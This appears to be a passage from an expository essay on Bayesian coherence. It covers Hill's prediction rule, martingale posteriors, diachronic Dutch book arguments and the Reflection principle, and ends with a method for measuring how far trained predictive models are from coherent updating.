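If the rule gives a complete distribution for the next observation after every possible history, there is always a joint belief that yields those predictions, and the agent can build it one observation at a time, as Dubins and Savage did. As long as she bets only on the next observation, no gambler can inflict a sure loss on her. But she may have no such joint belief with the other properties she wants, above all exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their joint probability, so that two heads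 followed by a tail is as likely as a tail followed by two heads.

### Hill's rule

Three measurements, 2, 3 and 7, divide the number line into four gaps: below 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 7, and above 7. A rule that the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1968 gives the next measurement a probability of 1/4 of falling in each gap, even though the gap from 3 to 7 is four times as wide as the gap from 2 to 3. In general, after n measurements without ties, each of the n + 1 gaps has probability 1/(n + 1). The rule does not specify how the probability is spread within a gap.

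Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, recommends the rule for people who know very little about the shape of the population. He thinks it is exactly right for data on a "rubbery" scale, where only the order of the values is meaningful, and often a good approximation for quantities like penguin weights.

Part of the rule follows from exchangeability alone. Before anyone takes a measurement, the fourth is equally likely to be the smallest, second smallest, third smallest or largest of the four. Hill's rule keeps these probabilities after the first three measurements are known, whatever they are. R. A. Fisher suggested this step in 1939. Arthur Dempster stated it precisely in 1963 and thought it had no Bayesian interpretation. The rule is wrong for anyone with relevant knowledge. If the first adult you measure is 210 cm tall, the rule gives a probability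 of 1/2 that the next will be taller, which is too high.

Conformal prediction, a popular method for putting error bars on machine-learning forecasts, relies only on what exchangeability guarantees. With 19 measurements, the range from the smallest to the largest will contain the next one with probability 18/20, or 90 per cent, averaged over all the data sets that might have arisen. Hill's rule assigns the same 90 per cent given the particular 19 measurements observed.

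Familiar models agree with the rule when n is 1 or 2. If measurements are normal with variance 1 and the prior for their mean is flat, the forecast after one measurement is normal and centred on it, so the next is equally likely to be above or below it. Harold Jeffreys assumed the rule for two normal measurements with unknown mean and variance. With a flat prior on the mean and on the logarithm of the standard deviation, the forecast for the third measurement is a t-distribution with 1 degree of freedom, centred midway between the first two, with a scale of √3/2 times the distance between them. The probability that the third measurement falls between the first two is therefore exactly 1/3.

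Both of these priors are improper, and Hill proved in 1968 that this is unavoidable. No countably additive distribution satisfies his rule if the observations are exchangeable and ties have probability 0. The case of one observation shows why. Suppose X₂ is equally likely to be above or below X₁, whatever X₁ is, and let a be any number. Averaging over the values of X₁ above a gives

P(X₂ > X₁ > a) = ½ × P(X₁ > a).

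By exchangeability, if both observations exceed a, each is equally likely to be the larger, so the left-hand side is also half the probability that both exceed a. Therefore, with probability 1, X₂ exceeds a whenever X₁ does, and vice versa. So the probability that a lies between them is 0.

Between any two different numbers there is a fraction, and there are only countably many fractions. If each fraction has probability 0 of lying between X₁ and X₂, then by countable additivity the probability that any of them does is also 0. X₁ and X₂ would then be equal, which contradicts the assumption about ties. For larger n, the same argument applies to the two largest observations.

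A finitely additive probability avoids this problem because it allows infinitely many events of probability zero to have positive probability together. For any given number, an agent who follows the rule is certain that both observations will be on the same side of it, yet she is also certain that they will differ. Lane and Sudderth (1978) proved in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference* that finitely additive distributions with the required properties exist for every n.

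### Is Hill's rule open to a sure loss?

Hill reports that the 1978 paper showed his rule to be coherent in de Finetti's sense, even when the agent applies it at every sample size, and that a 1984 paper by Lane and Sudderth showed it to be predictively coherent too. *Conformal Prediction == Bayes?* gives a contrary account, in which Lane and Sudderth proved in 1975 that no finitely additive exchangeable distribution satisfying the rule at every sample size can be conglomerable, and that an agent who adopts one is therefore open to a sure loss. Its bibliography lists "Coherent predictive inference" twice, under 1975 and 1984. Hill's history of his rule mentions no 1975 paper.

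Hill's account is more reliable. Like every merely finitely additive probability, a distribution satisfying the rule fails to be conglomerable in some partition. This leads to a sure loss only if the agent will observe which member of that partition is true. Someone who uses Hill's rule observes one measurement after another, but the proof in *Conformal Prediction == Bayes?* relies on a partition of facts about the infinite tail of the sequence, which nobody will ever observe.

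The proof also has a gap. It needs an event about the tail whose probability is below 1 overall but equal to 1 given each member of a countable partition. Each member has positive probability, and the partition is supposed to be fine enough to determine every such event. The event must then be a union of members, apart from a set of probability 0. Since it has probability 1 given each member, it must be the union of all of them, so its overall probability is also 1. The paper also concludes, correctly, that no countably additive exchangeable distribution satisfies the rule at every sample size, but this already follows from Hill's 1968 theorem.

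### Martingale posteriors

In work with Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker, Fong (2022) uses forecasts of the next observation in place of a prior. On their view, a statistician is uncertain about a population's mean, for example, only because she hasn't seen the rest of the population. So she simulates the rest. She draws a value at random from her forecast, adds it to the data, makes a new forecast, and continues until the mean stabilizes. She then repeats the simulation many times, starting from the original data each time. The distribution of the resulting means is her martingale posterior.

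The forecasts must not drift in a predictable direction during the simulation. Let pₙ(B) be the forecast probability, after n observations, that the next one will fall in B. The martingale condition must now hold at every step:

E[pₙ₊₁(B) | the first n observations] = pₙ(B),

where the average is over the next observation, drawn from the forecast pₙ. For example, a common rule for coins forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. After 3 heads in 4 tosses the forecast is 4/6. It will rise to 5/7 if the next toss is heads and fall to 4/7 if it is tails, and 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6. Forecasts that satisfy the condition converge as the simulation goes on, because they are probabilities and so can't wander off without limit.

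Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, illustrate the method with a normal forecast that has variance 1 and is centred on the mean of the data so far. After ten observations, the simulated eleventh changes the mean by its forecast error divided by 11, the twelfth by its error divided by 12, and so on. The final mean therefore has variance 1/11² + 1/12² + …, or about 0.095. A Bayesian with a flat prior gets 0.1, because her forecast after m observations has the larger variance 1 + 1/m, which allows for her uncertainty about the mean. Using her forecast in the simulation makes the sum exactly 0.1.

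The simpler forecast satisfies the martingale condition for the mean but not for every event. Given the ten observations, the distribution of the twelfth is slightly more spread out than that of the eleventh, so the twelfth is more likely to be very large. When the condition holds for every event, all future observations have the same distribution given the data. Statisticians call such a sequence conditionally identically distributed, a weaker property than exchangeability.

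Bissiri and colleagues stress that they do not model the observed data. They start after the data are in, so a gambler has no earlier prices to trade against and can show their forecasts to be incoherent only by betting on future observations.

### Reversed forecasts

An agent who satisfies the martingale condition can still face a sure loss if she also posts odds on combinations of observations. Let Y and Z be fair coins that agree with probability 0.9, and suppose the agent will see Z first. She should forecast heads for Y with probability 0.9 if Z lands heads and 0.1 if Z lands tails. Suppose she swaps these forecasts. They still average to 0.5, which is her present forecast for Y, so she satisfies the martingale condition.

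Now suppose she also posts odds on Y and Z together. Today she will buy a ticket on "Y equals Z" for 0.90. After seeing Z, whatever its value, she gives Y a probability of 0.1 of matching it and will sell the ticket for 0.10, so she loses 0.80 in every outcome. The averaging condition in the 1985 theorem rules out these odds because it also covers events that involve both Y and Z.

If she posts prices only for Y and Z separately, no gambler can be sure of taking money from her, because her prices are exactly those of someone who believes that the coins agree with probability 0.1. That belief may be badly wrong, and a gambler who knows how the coins behave can expect to win 0.80 on each ticket, but her prices are consistent. The martingale condition therefore shows that a joint belief exists. The 1985 theorem shows that the agent updates by the joint belief she has announced. Reason, Shirvaikar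 and colleagues use conditions like these to test trained models.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

An agent's current forecast, even if it satisfies the martingale condition, does not determine what she expects of the next several observations together. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives an example about components that each fail with an unknown probability θ. The expected value of θ is 0.1, so the forecast probability that a single component fails is also 0.1. The probability that the next four all fail is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 if θ is certainly 0.1, but about 0.00065 if θ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19.

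For two components, the probability that both fail is the variance of θ plus the square of its mean. Each further component adds one more moment, the average of a higher power of θ. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that a martingale posterior for exchangeable yes-or-no data determines every forecast, however far ahead, if and only if it specifies the whole distribution of the limit of the single-step forecasts. Treating the current forecast as the true θ scores worse than averaging over that distribution, under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless θ is already certain. The difference disappears as the data accumulate.

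This result is less of a problem for martingale posteriors than it may seem, because the simulation requires a forecast for every history the statistician might generate, and multiplying the forecasts along any run of observations gives that run's probability. The result matters when someone reports only the current forecast, or treats the limit as an unknown chance without checking that the observations are exchangeable.

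The second mistake can be large. Polson and Zantedeschi's example of a martingale that depends on the order of the tosses is a martingale for a fair coin, but not if each toss lands heads with the forecast probability. Moving the forecast one fifth of the way towards each result does give a martingale in that case. From 0.5, the forecast goes to 0.6 after heads or 0.4 after tails, so its expected value stays at 0.5. The order of the tosses still matters, since the rule gives a tail followed by two heads a probability of 0.104 and two heads followed by a tail a probability of 0.096.

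By this rule, the probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The steps never get smaller, so the forecasts can converge only to 0 or 1, and the martingale posterior gives probability 1/2 to each. Someone who read it as a posterior for the coin's true chance of heads would put the probability of two heads at 0.50. If she posted both prices, a gambler could buy a bet on two heads from her for 0.30 and immediately sell it back to her for 0.50.

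### Simulating from Hill's rule

Bissiri and colleagues use Hill's rule to generate the unseen data. They consider values between 0 and 1, and complete the rule by spreading the probability evenly within each gap. The completed rule is an ordinary countably additive model for future data. This is consistent with Hill's theorem only because the simulated values aren't exchangeable.

A single observation at 0.5 is enough to show that the rule violates the martingale condition. The forecast probability that the next value is below 0.05 is half of 0.05/0.5, or 0.05. The probability that the value after that is below 0.05, averaged over where the next one falls, is about 0.073. The two probabilities differ because the next observation can land near the edge and create a narrow gap, which has the same probability as a wide one. If the agent thinks the two values are exchangeable and posts 0.05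 for both, the averaging condition fails, and a gambler can take almost 0.023 from her for certain.

The condition holds exactly for the original gaps. With three observations, each of the four gaps has probability 1/4. If the next value falls in a particular gap, it splits that gap in two, and the original gap's probability rises to 2/5. Otherwise it falls to 1/5. The average is 1/4 × 2/5 + 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/4.

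Bissiri and colleagues prove that the simulated data are asymptotically exchangeable, which means that values far enough along the sequence behave more and more like exchangeable ones. After m observations, the forecast probability that the next value is at most x differs from the proportion of the data at or below x by no more than 1/(m + 1). The average of the data, or of their squares or any higher powers, is therefore expected to rise by at most 1/(m + 1)² at each step. These amounts have a finite sum, so the averages converge, and so does the whole distribution of the data. The limit varies between simulations, and the posterior is the distribution of these limits.

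The older Bayesian bootstrap avoids the drift by drawing each new value from the values already in the data. Its simulated data are exactly exchangeable, but they never include a value that nobody has observed. Hill's rule can produce new values, though its early steps aren't exchangeable. This departure from exchangeability is small when there are plenty of data, and it doesn't prevent the posterior from existing. However, a simulation from Hill's rule can't represent the beliefs of someone who regards the next few observations as exchangeable.

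### Different senses of coherence

A forecasting rule can satisfy the martingale condition and still be beaten by another rule whatever the truth is. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, show this with the simplest forecast for a coin, the proportion of heads so far. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the forecast is 0.75. The next toss will move it to 0.80 or 0.60, which average to 0.75 when weighted by the forecast probabilities of heads and tails.

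They score forecasts by log loss, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. After three heads, the simple forecast gives tails probability 0, so the penalty is infinite if tails comes next. That sequence has positive probability whenever the chance of heads is strictly between 0 and 1, so the expected penalty is infinite too. A Bayesian whose forecast is (h + ½)/(n + 1) would give heads probability 0.875 after three heads, and her expected penalty is always finite.

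An agent who starts at 0.5 and then uses the proportion of heads so far as her forecast for the next toss doesn't face a sure loss, because her forecasts are the same as those of someone who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails. After the first toss she expects every later one to match it. If one doesn't, she has seen something to which she gave probability 0, and coherence doesn't restrict how she responds.

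Polson and Zantedeschi distinguish three properties that people call coherence: making forecasts that average correctly according to the forecaster's own probabilities, updating from a single prior, and using a rule that no other rule beats at every parameter value. Updating from a single prior guarantees the first property. The first does not guarantee the third, because forecasting with the observed proportion of heads averages correctly but is beaten by another rule. They also compare the third property with standards for sequential tests, prediction sets and long-run average loss. For each ordered pair of these four standards, they construct a system that meets the first and fails the second.

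### Betting against changing forecasts

A real forecaster may have no prediction rule. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) considers a weather forecaster who announces, each morning, probabilities for rain or no rain on all the remaining days. By the next morning he has learned whether it rained and has also received data from weather stations around the world, so it would be foolish to condition only on whether it rained.

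Vovk proves that such a forecaster can never be incoherent in the sense of offering a riskless gain. For any sequence of forecasts and any sequence of results, if each forecast gives every possible future a positive probability, there is a larger model in which he conditioned on everything he learned and, with positive probability, arrived at exactly those forecasts. Even the agent whose probability for "Y equals Z" drops from 0.90 to 0.10 might have received a tip about Y. She is open to a sure loss only if the gambler knows beforehand that she will drop to 0.10 whatever happens.

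A gambler can still collect evidence against the forecaster. In Vovk's protocol, a player called Sceptic starts with capital of 1 and must never risk letting it fall below 0. He buys or sells tickets on the whole future at today's prices, closes his position at tomorrow's prices, and then trades again. If his capital becomes large, the forecasts do not match reality.

Suppose Sceptic suspects that the forecasts for the two coins are reversed. He sells ten tickets on "Y equals Z" at 0.90, which brings his cash to 10. If the price falls to 0.10 after Z lands, he buys them back for 1 and has 9 left. If the forecaster had conditioned, the price would have stayed at 0.90 and Sceptic would have ended with the 1 he started with. The gain isn't certain, because the price could have risen almost to 1 and left him with almost nothing. If the same thing happens with a second pair of coins, he can raise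 his capital to 81.

Vovk separates Sceptic's gains into those from bets on the next observation and those from bets on the difference between the new forecast and the one that conditioning would have produced. In the coin example, all the profit comes from the second kind of bet. If the forecaster always conditions, the two forecasts never differ, and Sceptic can test him fully by betting only on the next observation.

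Forecasts for the whole future soon become unmanageable, because forecasting rain or no rain takes 127 probabilities for a week and more than a billion for thirty days. Vovk therefore adapts the protocol to forecasts that cover only the next K observations. When K is 1, each day's weather is forecast only once, so Sceptic cannot resell a bet before the result is known. With a K of 7, the forecaster revises his probability for a given day six times before it arrives, and Sceptic can bet on every revision.

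## Does a sure loss show that a believer is irrational?

A theorem about bets does not by itself tell anyone how to think. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gets from the theorem to a norm with three premises. The first states what an agent with given credences ought to pay for a single bet and for a whole set of bets. The second is the theorem together with its converse: violating the norm leads to a sure loss, and satisfying it does not. The third is that an agent who can avoid such a loss is irrational if she doesn't. When the norm is about updating, the first and third premises rely on six claims:

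- an agent's credences fix the prices at which she should trade;
- if she should accept each of several bets, she should accept them all together;
- the value of money to her is proportional to its amount;
- the gambler knows how she will update;
- a sure loss that she could have avoided is a defect;
- it is a defect in her reasoning even if she makes the bets on different days.

### Prices, packages and money

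Ramsey and de Finetti had little trouble with the first claim, because they defined credences in terms of betting preferences. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, argues against this definition. Suppose that being confident of P consists partly in being willing to pay for a prize that depends on P. By the same reasoning, it should also consist partly in being confident of "P or Q". But the probability laws are useful as norms only because people can be confident of P without being confident enough of "P or Q". If that is possible, people can also be confident of P without being willing to pay for the prize. A creature with beliefs but no preferences could be more confident of P than of "P or Q", and its beliefs would be faulty even though it would never bet.

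Christensen instead proposes that credences justify prices. A credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at 2 to 1, other things being equal, even if the agent refuses the bet because she dislikes risk. The argument can start from this view, but the first claim then becomes a judgement about what is reasonable, which the theorem cannot prove.

The second claim is most controversial in the argument for additive credences. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent may value a package of bets at less than the sum of its parts, and that forbidding this comes close to assuming additivity. The argument about updating needs a much weaker assumption, because the agent's credences on each day are already probabilities. In the earlier example, she had credence 0.5 that a committee would endorse a bill and 0.6 that the bill would pass if endorsed, but she planned to post only 0.40 on its passing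 once it was endorsed. The gambler can sell her a single contract that pays her 0.60 if the committee endorses the bill and it passes, and costs her 0.40 if the committee endorses it and it fails. Today the contract is worth 0.3 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.10 to her. Whatever the committee decides, the contract will then be worth nothing to her. She buys it for 0.10 and gives it back for nothing, so the gambler doesn't rely on her adding up the values of separate bets.

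People do not value money in exact proportion to its amount. Someone who has 100 dollars and values money by its square root would find betting all of it on a fair coin at even odds as bad as losing 50 dollars. But she would find an even bet of 1 dollar only as bad as losing a quarter of a cent, so a premium of one cent would more than compensate her. When the gambler halves all his stakes, the agent's guaranteed loss also halves, but the payment she needs to accept the risk falls to about a quarter. With small enough stakes, he can therefore compensate her for the risk and still profit.

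### Why the converse theorem matters

The gambler could also reverse his trades. If the agent sells him the contract on the bill today for 0.10 and takes it back for nothing after the decision, she gains 0.10 in every outcome. Alan Hájek made the same point about credences held at a single time in *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005). Whenever an agent's prices violate the probability laws, one set of fair bets guarantees her a loss and another guarantees her a profit, so it is unclear why the loss should count against her more than the profit counts in her favour.

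Hájek's solution is to consider every bet that the agent regards as fair or better. Sure gains are then available to everyone, including someone who conditionalizes, since she will pay 0.90 for a ticket that is certain to pay 1. But only those who violate the norm are open to sure losses, because by the converse theorem, no finite set of bets that a conditionalizer regards as fair or better can guarantee her a loss.

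The argument therefore has force only where obeying the norm protects the agent from a sure loss. Conditionalizing can lead to a sure loss when she might learn either of two overlapping propositions. It also fails to protect the agent in the secret coin toss, whose finitely additive credences will make her certain of heads whatever number she sees. Since she already conditionalizes, the loss can only be a reason for her to change her present credences.

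### Trusting your future credences

Bas van Fraassen used a sure-loss argument in *Belief and the Will* (1984) to defend a more demanding principle, which he called Reflection. Let c be an agent's present credence function and c₁ her future one. Reflection requires that

c(H | c₁(H) = r) = r

whenever she gives some positive credence to having a future credence of r in H. If she supposes that she will be 80 per cent confident of rain tomorrow, for example, she should be 80 per cent confident of it on that supposition. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale condition.

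The argument uses Lewis's strategy with "my new credence in H is r" as the evidence. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, illustrates it with someone who is certain that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks, but knows that after ten drinks she would be certain that she could. She assigns probability 1/2 to having ten drinks tonight. The gambler offers her one bet while she is sober and, if she drinks, another while she is drunk.

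| Outcome | First bet | Second bet | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, can drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Drinks, cannot drive safely | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Does not drink | −1 | no deal | −1 |

While sober, she expects to gain ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 from the first bet. When drunk, she is certain that she will win the second, yet she loses 1 in every outcome.

This looks like a reason to distrust the argument, because her present opinion is plainly sensible. If she knew that she would have ten drinks, Reflection would require her to be certain now that she could drive safely afterwards.

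Maher also imagines a drug that will make you certain that a coin will land heads or certain that it will land tails, but you don't know which. You can bet on the coin, winning 1 dollar if you are right and losing 2 dollars if you are wrong. If you satisfied Reflection, you would expect to win 1 dollar by taking the drug and betting. But if the drug's effect doesn't depend on how the coin will land, you should expect to lose 50 cents.

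Ordinary forgetting also exposes you to a sure loss. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that you had toast this morning, and you know that in a year you will be only 30 per cent sure. A gambler can sell you a ticket today for 0.99 that pays 1 if you had toast, then buy it back next year for 0.30. You could avoid the loss only by remembering better next year or by lowering your credence to 0.30 now, which would make your beliefs worse because you would be ignoring what you remember.

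Van Fraassen defended Reflection by treating a credence as a commitment. He thought that someone who would not stand behind her future credences lacks integrity, like someone who says "I promise to marry you, but I might not do it." Maher replies that the drinker doesn't expect to break any commitment, since she will act on the credences she has when drunk. She only thinks now that those credences would be foolish, as you might think it would be foolish to promise to marry a particular person.

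Restricting the principle doesn't help much either. If it covers only changes with respectable causes, such as testimony, a persuasive speaker who knows nothing provides another counterexample. If it covers only changes that the agent regards as learning, it becomes trivial, because Maher thinks that regarding a change as learning means satisfying Reflection for it.

### Declining the first bet

Maher thinks the mistake is assuming that the drinker would take the first bet. If she knows that the second bet is coming and that she will accept it, she can see that taking the first will leave her down 1 whatever happens. Refusing leaves her at 0, so she refuses. She can still regard the odds as fair, just as you could refuse a fair bet because you would have to pay tax on any winnings.

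She might not be certain that the gambler will return. If he returns with probability p whenever she drinks, the first bet is worth 0.5 − 1.5p to her, so she should take it when p is below 1/3. She may then lose, but it is not irrational to accept a risk for an expected profit. Maher makes the same objection to Lewis's argument for conditionalizing.

Skyrms replied in 1993 that the theorem contains no mistake, because it concerns an agent who posts prices and honours them. He also considered a stricter standard, under which the gambler must reveal his whole strategy and the agent may look ahead before deciding. Even under that standard, if the agent refuses today's bets, the gambler can still offer more tomorrow.

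In the bill example, suppose the agent refuses all of today's bets. If the committee endorses the bill, the gambler will still offer 0.40 for a ticket on its passing, and she will still sell. By her present credences, that ticket will then be worth 0.60, so she expects refusing today to cost her 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, the same as her sure loss if she accepts. If the gambler also pays a premium of 0.01 on each trade, her expected loss is 0.095 if she refuses and 0.065 if she accepts. She therefore prefers the sure loss, even though she would gain 0.41 if she refused and the committee endorsed the bill but it failed.

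The gambler's threat to return is credible. If he shares the agent's prior and conditionalizes, he will value the ticket at 0.60 after an endorsement and want to buy it for 0.40. Skyrms also lets the agent choose an updating rule before the gambler bets. Conditionalizing gives her an expected loss of 0, and any rule the gambler can exploit gives her a positive expected loss, so she does best by conditionalizing.

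This reply protects the sure-loss theorem for conditionalizing, but the same reasoning applies to Maher's drinker. If she refuses the first bet, the gambler can still offer her the second when she is drunk. While sober, she expects this to cost her ½ × 3 = 1.5, so she too prefers a sure loss of 1. Looking ahead therefore gives no reason to accept the argument for conditionalizing and reject the one for Reflection. Whether a sure loss shows that an agent is irrational depends on whether she can choose how her credences will change. She has reason not to choose a bad updating rule, but someone whose drink is spiked makes no such choice.

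Even choosing freely to violate conditionalizing can be sensible. In another of Maher's examples, you think there is a 90 per cent chance that an acquaintance knows how a coin will land, but you know that talking to him would make you certain of whatever he said. With the same bet as before, you expect to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 dollars by talking to him. If you stay away, you won't bet and will gain nothing. If you could hear him and become only 90 per cent confident, you would make the same bet and do just as well, but that option isn't available.

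Maher proves that, other things being equal, a change that violates Reflection never has a higher expected value than one that satisfies it. That condition fails here, because talking to him is the only way to get the information.

Skyrms agrees that rationality doesn't require coherence no matter what. He considers Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that he can safely sail towards them. Ulysses could make this change of belief conform to conditionalizing by becoming certain now that sailing towards them will be safe if he hears the song. Skyrms denies that he should, and points out that this earlier change would also need a justification.

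### Conditionalizing without Reflection

Rescorla tries to separate the two principles by looking at what the gambler must know. Van Fraassen's gambler returns exactly when the agent's new credence is r, so he must be able to detect that credence without error.

Suppose an art buyer gives probability 0.4 to leaving a gallery 90 per cent confident that a painting is genuine. She thinks that if she does, the dealer's charm will be partly responsible, and the probability that the painting is genuine will be only 0.5. Today the gambler buys a ticket on "genuine" from her for 0.50, on the condition that they will cancel the sale unless her credence becomes 0.90. He also sells her, for 0.16, a side bet that pays 0.40 if her credence becomes 0.90. If she leaves 90 per cent confident, he sells her a ticket on "genuine" for 0.90. She loses 0.16 whether or not she leaves that confident, and whether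 or not the painting is genuine.

But suppose he misreads her and makes no offer when she is 90 per cent confident. If the painting is a fake, she gains 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74. Rescorla argues that outcomes like this should count, because people can be wrong about each other's credences and even their own.

An agent who violates Reflection can then still conditionalize. If the buyer becomes certain that her credence is 0.90 and conditionalizes on this, her credence actually becomes 0.50. When the gambler also wrongly believes that it is 0.90 and offers her a ticket at that price, she turns it down. Rescorla shows that once we include such outcomes, no gambler can guarantee a loss for someone who has probabilistic credences and conditionalizes, whether or not she satisfies Reflection. Someone who plans to update in any other way is still open to a sure loss.

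This defence works only if the buyer thinks such mistakes are possible. If she is certain that she and the gambler will both read her credence correctly, she has ruled out every outcome in which she avoids the loss. Her suspicion of the dealer is still as reasonable as before, but she now also knows that she won't conditionalize on what she learns about herself, since that would give her a credence of 0.50 and her credence will be 0.90. The sure loss shows that her present and future credences conflict, and the fault is in the future ones.

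According to Mahtani's *Diachronic Dutch Books*, R. A. Briggs holds that people who violate conditionalization are incoherent, while those who violate Reflection may merely doubt themselves. Briggs separates the cases with a "suppositional test". Roughly, an updating plan is the same whatever happens, so we can hold it fixed when we ask how the bets turn out, whereas the bets against a self-doubter depend on which credences she comes to have. Mahtani argues that the test sets the wrong standard for coherence.

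*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) proposes a standard modelled on logical inconsistency. An agent is incoherent if she would accept a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the sentences involved, with logical words such as "and" and "not" keeping their usual meanings. The arguments for the probability laws pass this test, but the one for Reflection fails because the loss disappears if "my new credence is r" means something else. Mahtani leaves open whether the argument for conditionalizing passes. Rescorla agrees with her conclusion about Reflection but objects that people bet on what sentences actually mean, so other possible meanings are irrelevant.

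### One person or two

David Christensen had questioned the whole approach in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991). Suppose one sister has credence 0.60 that a bill will pass and the other has credence 0.40. A gambler can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the bill passes from the less confident sister for 0.40 and sell it to the other for 0.60. The sisters together lose 0.20 whether or not the bill passes, but this doesn't show that either is irrational or that they ought to agree. Christensen asks why we should treat one person's credences on two different days any differently.

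Sisters who share a bank account bear both losses together, just as a single person would, and they may still reasonably disagree about the bill. The shared account gives them a reason to coordinate their bets, but not to have the same beliefs.

Skyrms and Brad Armendt defend the argument with a better reply. They say that the agent has both her credences and her updating rule on the first day, and that the two already conflict. In his 1996 paper, Christensen takes up this idea and asks why, if so, the gambler should need to wait until the next day.

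Suppose Christensen is going out to dinner with his department. He has credence 0.5 that they will go to a restaurant called Thong Thai, and credence 0.9 that he will enjoy the meal if they do. But if he learns that they are going there, his rule is to have credence of only 0.8 that he will enjoy it. Consider a ticket that pays 100 dollars if he enjoys dinner there and is refunded if they go elsewhere. His present conditional credence makes 90 dollars a fair price for it. If he regards 0.8 as the reasonable response to learning where they are going, he also has a reason today to treat 80 dollars as fair. A gambler can sell him the ticket for 90 dollars and immediately buy it back for 80, then add a side bet on the restaurant so that Christensen loses 5 dollars in every outcome.

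All the bets now take place on one day, so the comparison with the two sisters no longer applies. It also does not matter whether anyone ever offers such bets. On this reading, the bets are a sign that his credences and his rule support conflicting prices.

Christensen remains cautious about the result because the argument works only if the believer has the right kind of commitment to the rule, and he admits that he can't say exactly what that is. Someone might commit to a rule because he thinks following it will please the gods, without considering its results reasonable. Such a commitment gives him no reason to bet today as he would bet tomorrow under the rule. A rule is also not a belief, so a mismatch between the rule and his credences is not quite the same as an inconsistency between two beliefs.

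### Changing one's mind without a plan

In *Against Conditionalization* (1990), Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos attacked the argument. One of their objections is that an agent needs only deductive logic to avoid a sure loss. Whatever her credences are, she can notice that a set of trades will lose in every outcome and refuse to complete it.

This policy has a cost over time. Suppose the agent in the bill example bought a called-off ticket for 0.60. The committee has since endorsed the bill, and her credence that it will pass is now 0.40. The gambler offers 0.41 for the ticket. If she refuses because selling would guarantee a loss, she gives up an expected gain of 0.01 by her own credences. She would sell if she had the same credences but someone had given her the ticket. She is behaving like an investor who won't sell a falling share because he paid more for it.

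The comparison with investors also supports the critics. People often buy a share for 60, hear bad news and sell it for 40. They lose 20 on the two trades without being irrational, because when they bought the share they had no reason to expect that they would later value it less.

Defenders reply that the norm governs plans. The agent in the bill example knew when she bought the ticket that she would sell it for less after an endorsement, even though she thought an endorsement would make the bill more likely to pass. An investor who planned to sell at 40 if the company reported good news would be open to the same criticism. Defenders who reply this way can no longer claim to have shown that an unplanned change of credence is irrational.

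### Plans or dispositions

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, argues that conditionalizing is a bad plan but a good disposition. It is natural to judge a plan by how it would turn out in the situations where you would carry it out. For plans about credences, Horowitz judges the results by their accuracy. If you are carrying out a plan to respond to E, then E is true, and you have also learned E, adopted the planned credence and, if the plan is a good one, responded rationally. Taking these further facts into account can favour a different response from conditionalizing on E alone.

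In Horowitz's example, you learn that she has chosen a salamander as a pet. It may be red or spotted, and conditionalizing gives you a credence of 0.5 in each. If she can match her choice to your belief, and will toss a coin if you are undecided, then a plan to become certain that the salamander is red will make you perfectly accurate if you carry it out, while a plan to stay at 0.5 will give you a squared error of 0.25. Horowitz still thinks that 0.5 is the rational response.

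Miriam Schoenfield suggests judging plans by what happens when people try to follow them. This standard can also favour plans other than conditionalizing. A pilot may have evidence that she has enough fuel, but know that the altitude may be impairing her judgement. If she tries to conditionalize, she may misread the evidence without noticing. She might do better with a simple plan to suspend judgement whenever she flies that high.

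Horowitz therefore prefers to defend the disposition to conditionalize, which we can assess from outside. If someone thinks that lizards are green, a disposition to conclude that a pet is blue on learning that it is a lizard is inaccurate according to his own beliefs, while a disposition to conclude that it is green is not. We need not expect a person with either disposition to take account of facts they haven't learned.

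These examples are a greater problem for arguments from accuracy than for the sure-loss argument. In Lewis's setting, the agent learns E exactly when E is true, so adding "I learn E" makes no difference. In the salamander case, the sure-loss argument doesn't determine which plan she should adopt, because the theorem requires only that her prices today fit her plan. If she plans to stay at 0.5, she avoids a sure loss as long as she prices a called-off ticket on "red" given "salamander" at 0.50 today. If she is sure that she will carry out the plan to become certain of "red", she avoids one with a price of 1.

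Whether a sure-loss argument should assess a believer's plans or her dispositions depends on whether the loss matters as a harm or as a sign of inconsistency. Christensen imagines being disposed, for emotional reasons, to feel confident of a friend's success as soon as he hears that the friend is trying to give up smoking. He doesn't endorse this response and wouldn't bet on it in advance. A gambler who knows about the disposition can take Christensen's money, but nothing Christensen now endorses conflicts with his present credences. Someone who endorses a bad plan but will never follow it does have conflicting attitudes now, though no gambler can profit from her later behaviour.

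## Measuring how far predictive models are from coherence

Anyone with a copy of a trained model can give it invented data, see how its forecasts change, and start again from the original. Reason and colleagues use trial runs like these to measure how far a model's updates are from coherent ones. A gambler can also use them to find out how the model will update, whereas critics of sure-loss arguments often object that he rarely knows how a person will change her mind.

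Their method needs no prior or statistical model. It applies to any procedure that produces a forecast P for some quantity Y and revises it when new data arrive. They draw the new data from the procedure's own forecast of them, let it update, and record its new forecast for Y. Averaging the new forecasts over many draws gives Q, the new forecast to expect if the procedure's forecast of the data is right. They call the procedure coherent for this quantity and this kind of update if P equals Q, which is the martingale condition. They don't use real data because a coherent procedure can still be wrong about the world, in which case real data would move its forecasts in one direction on average.

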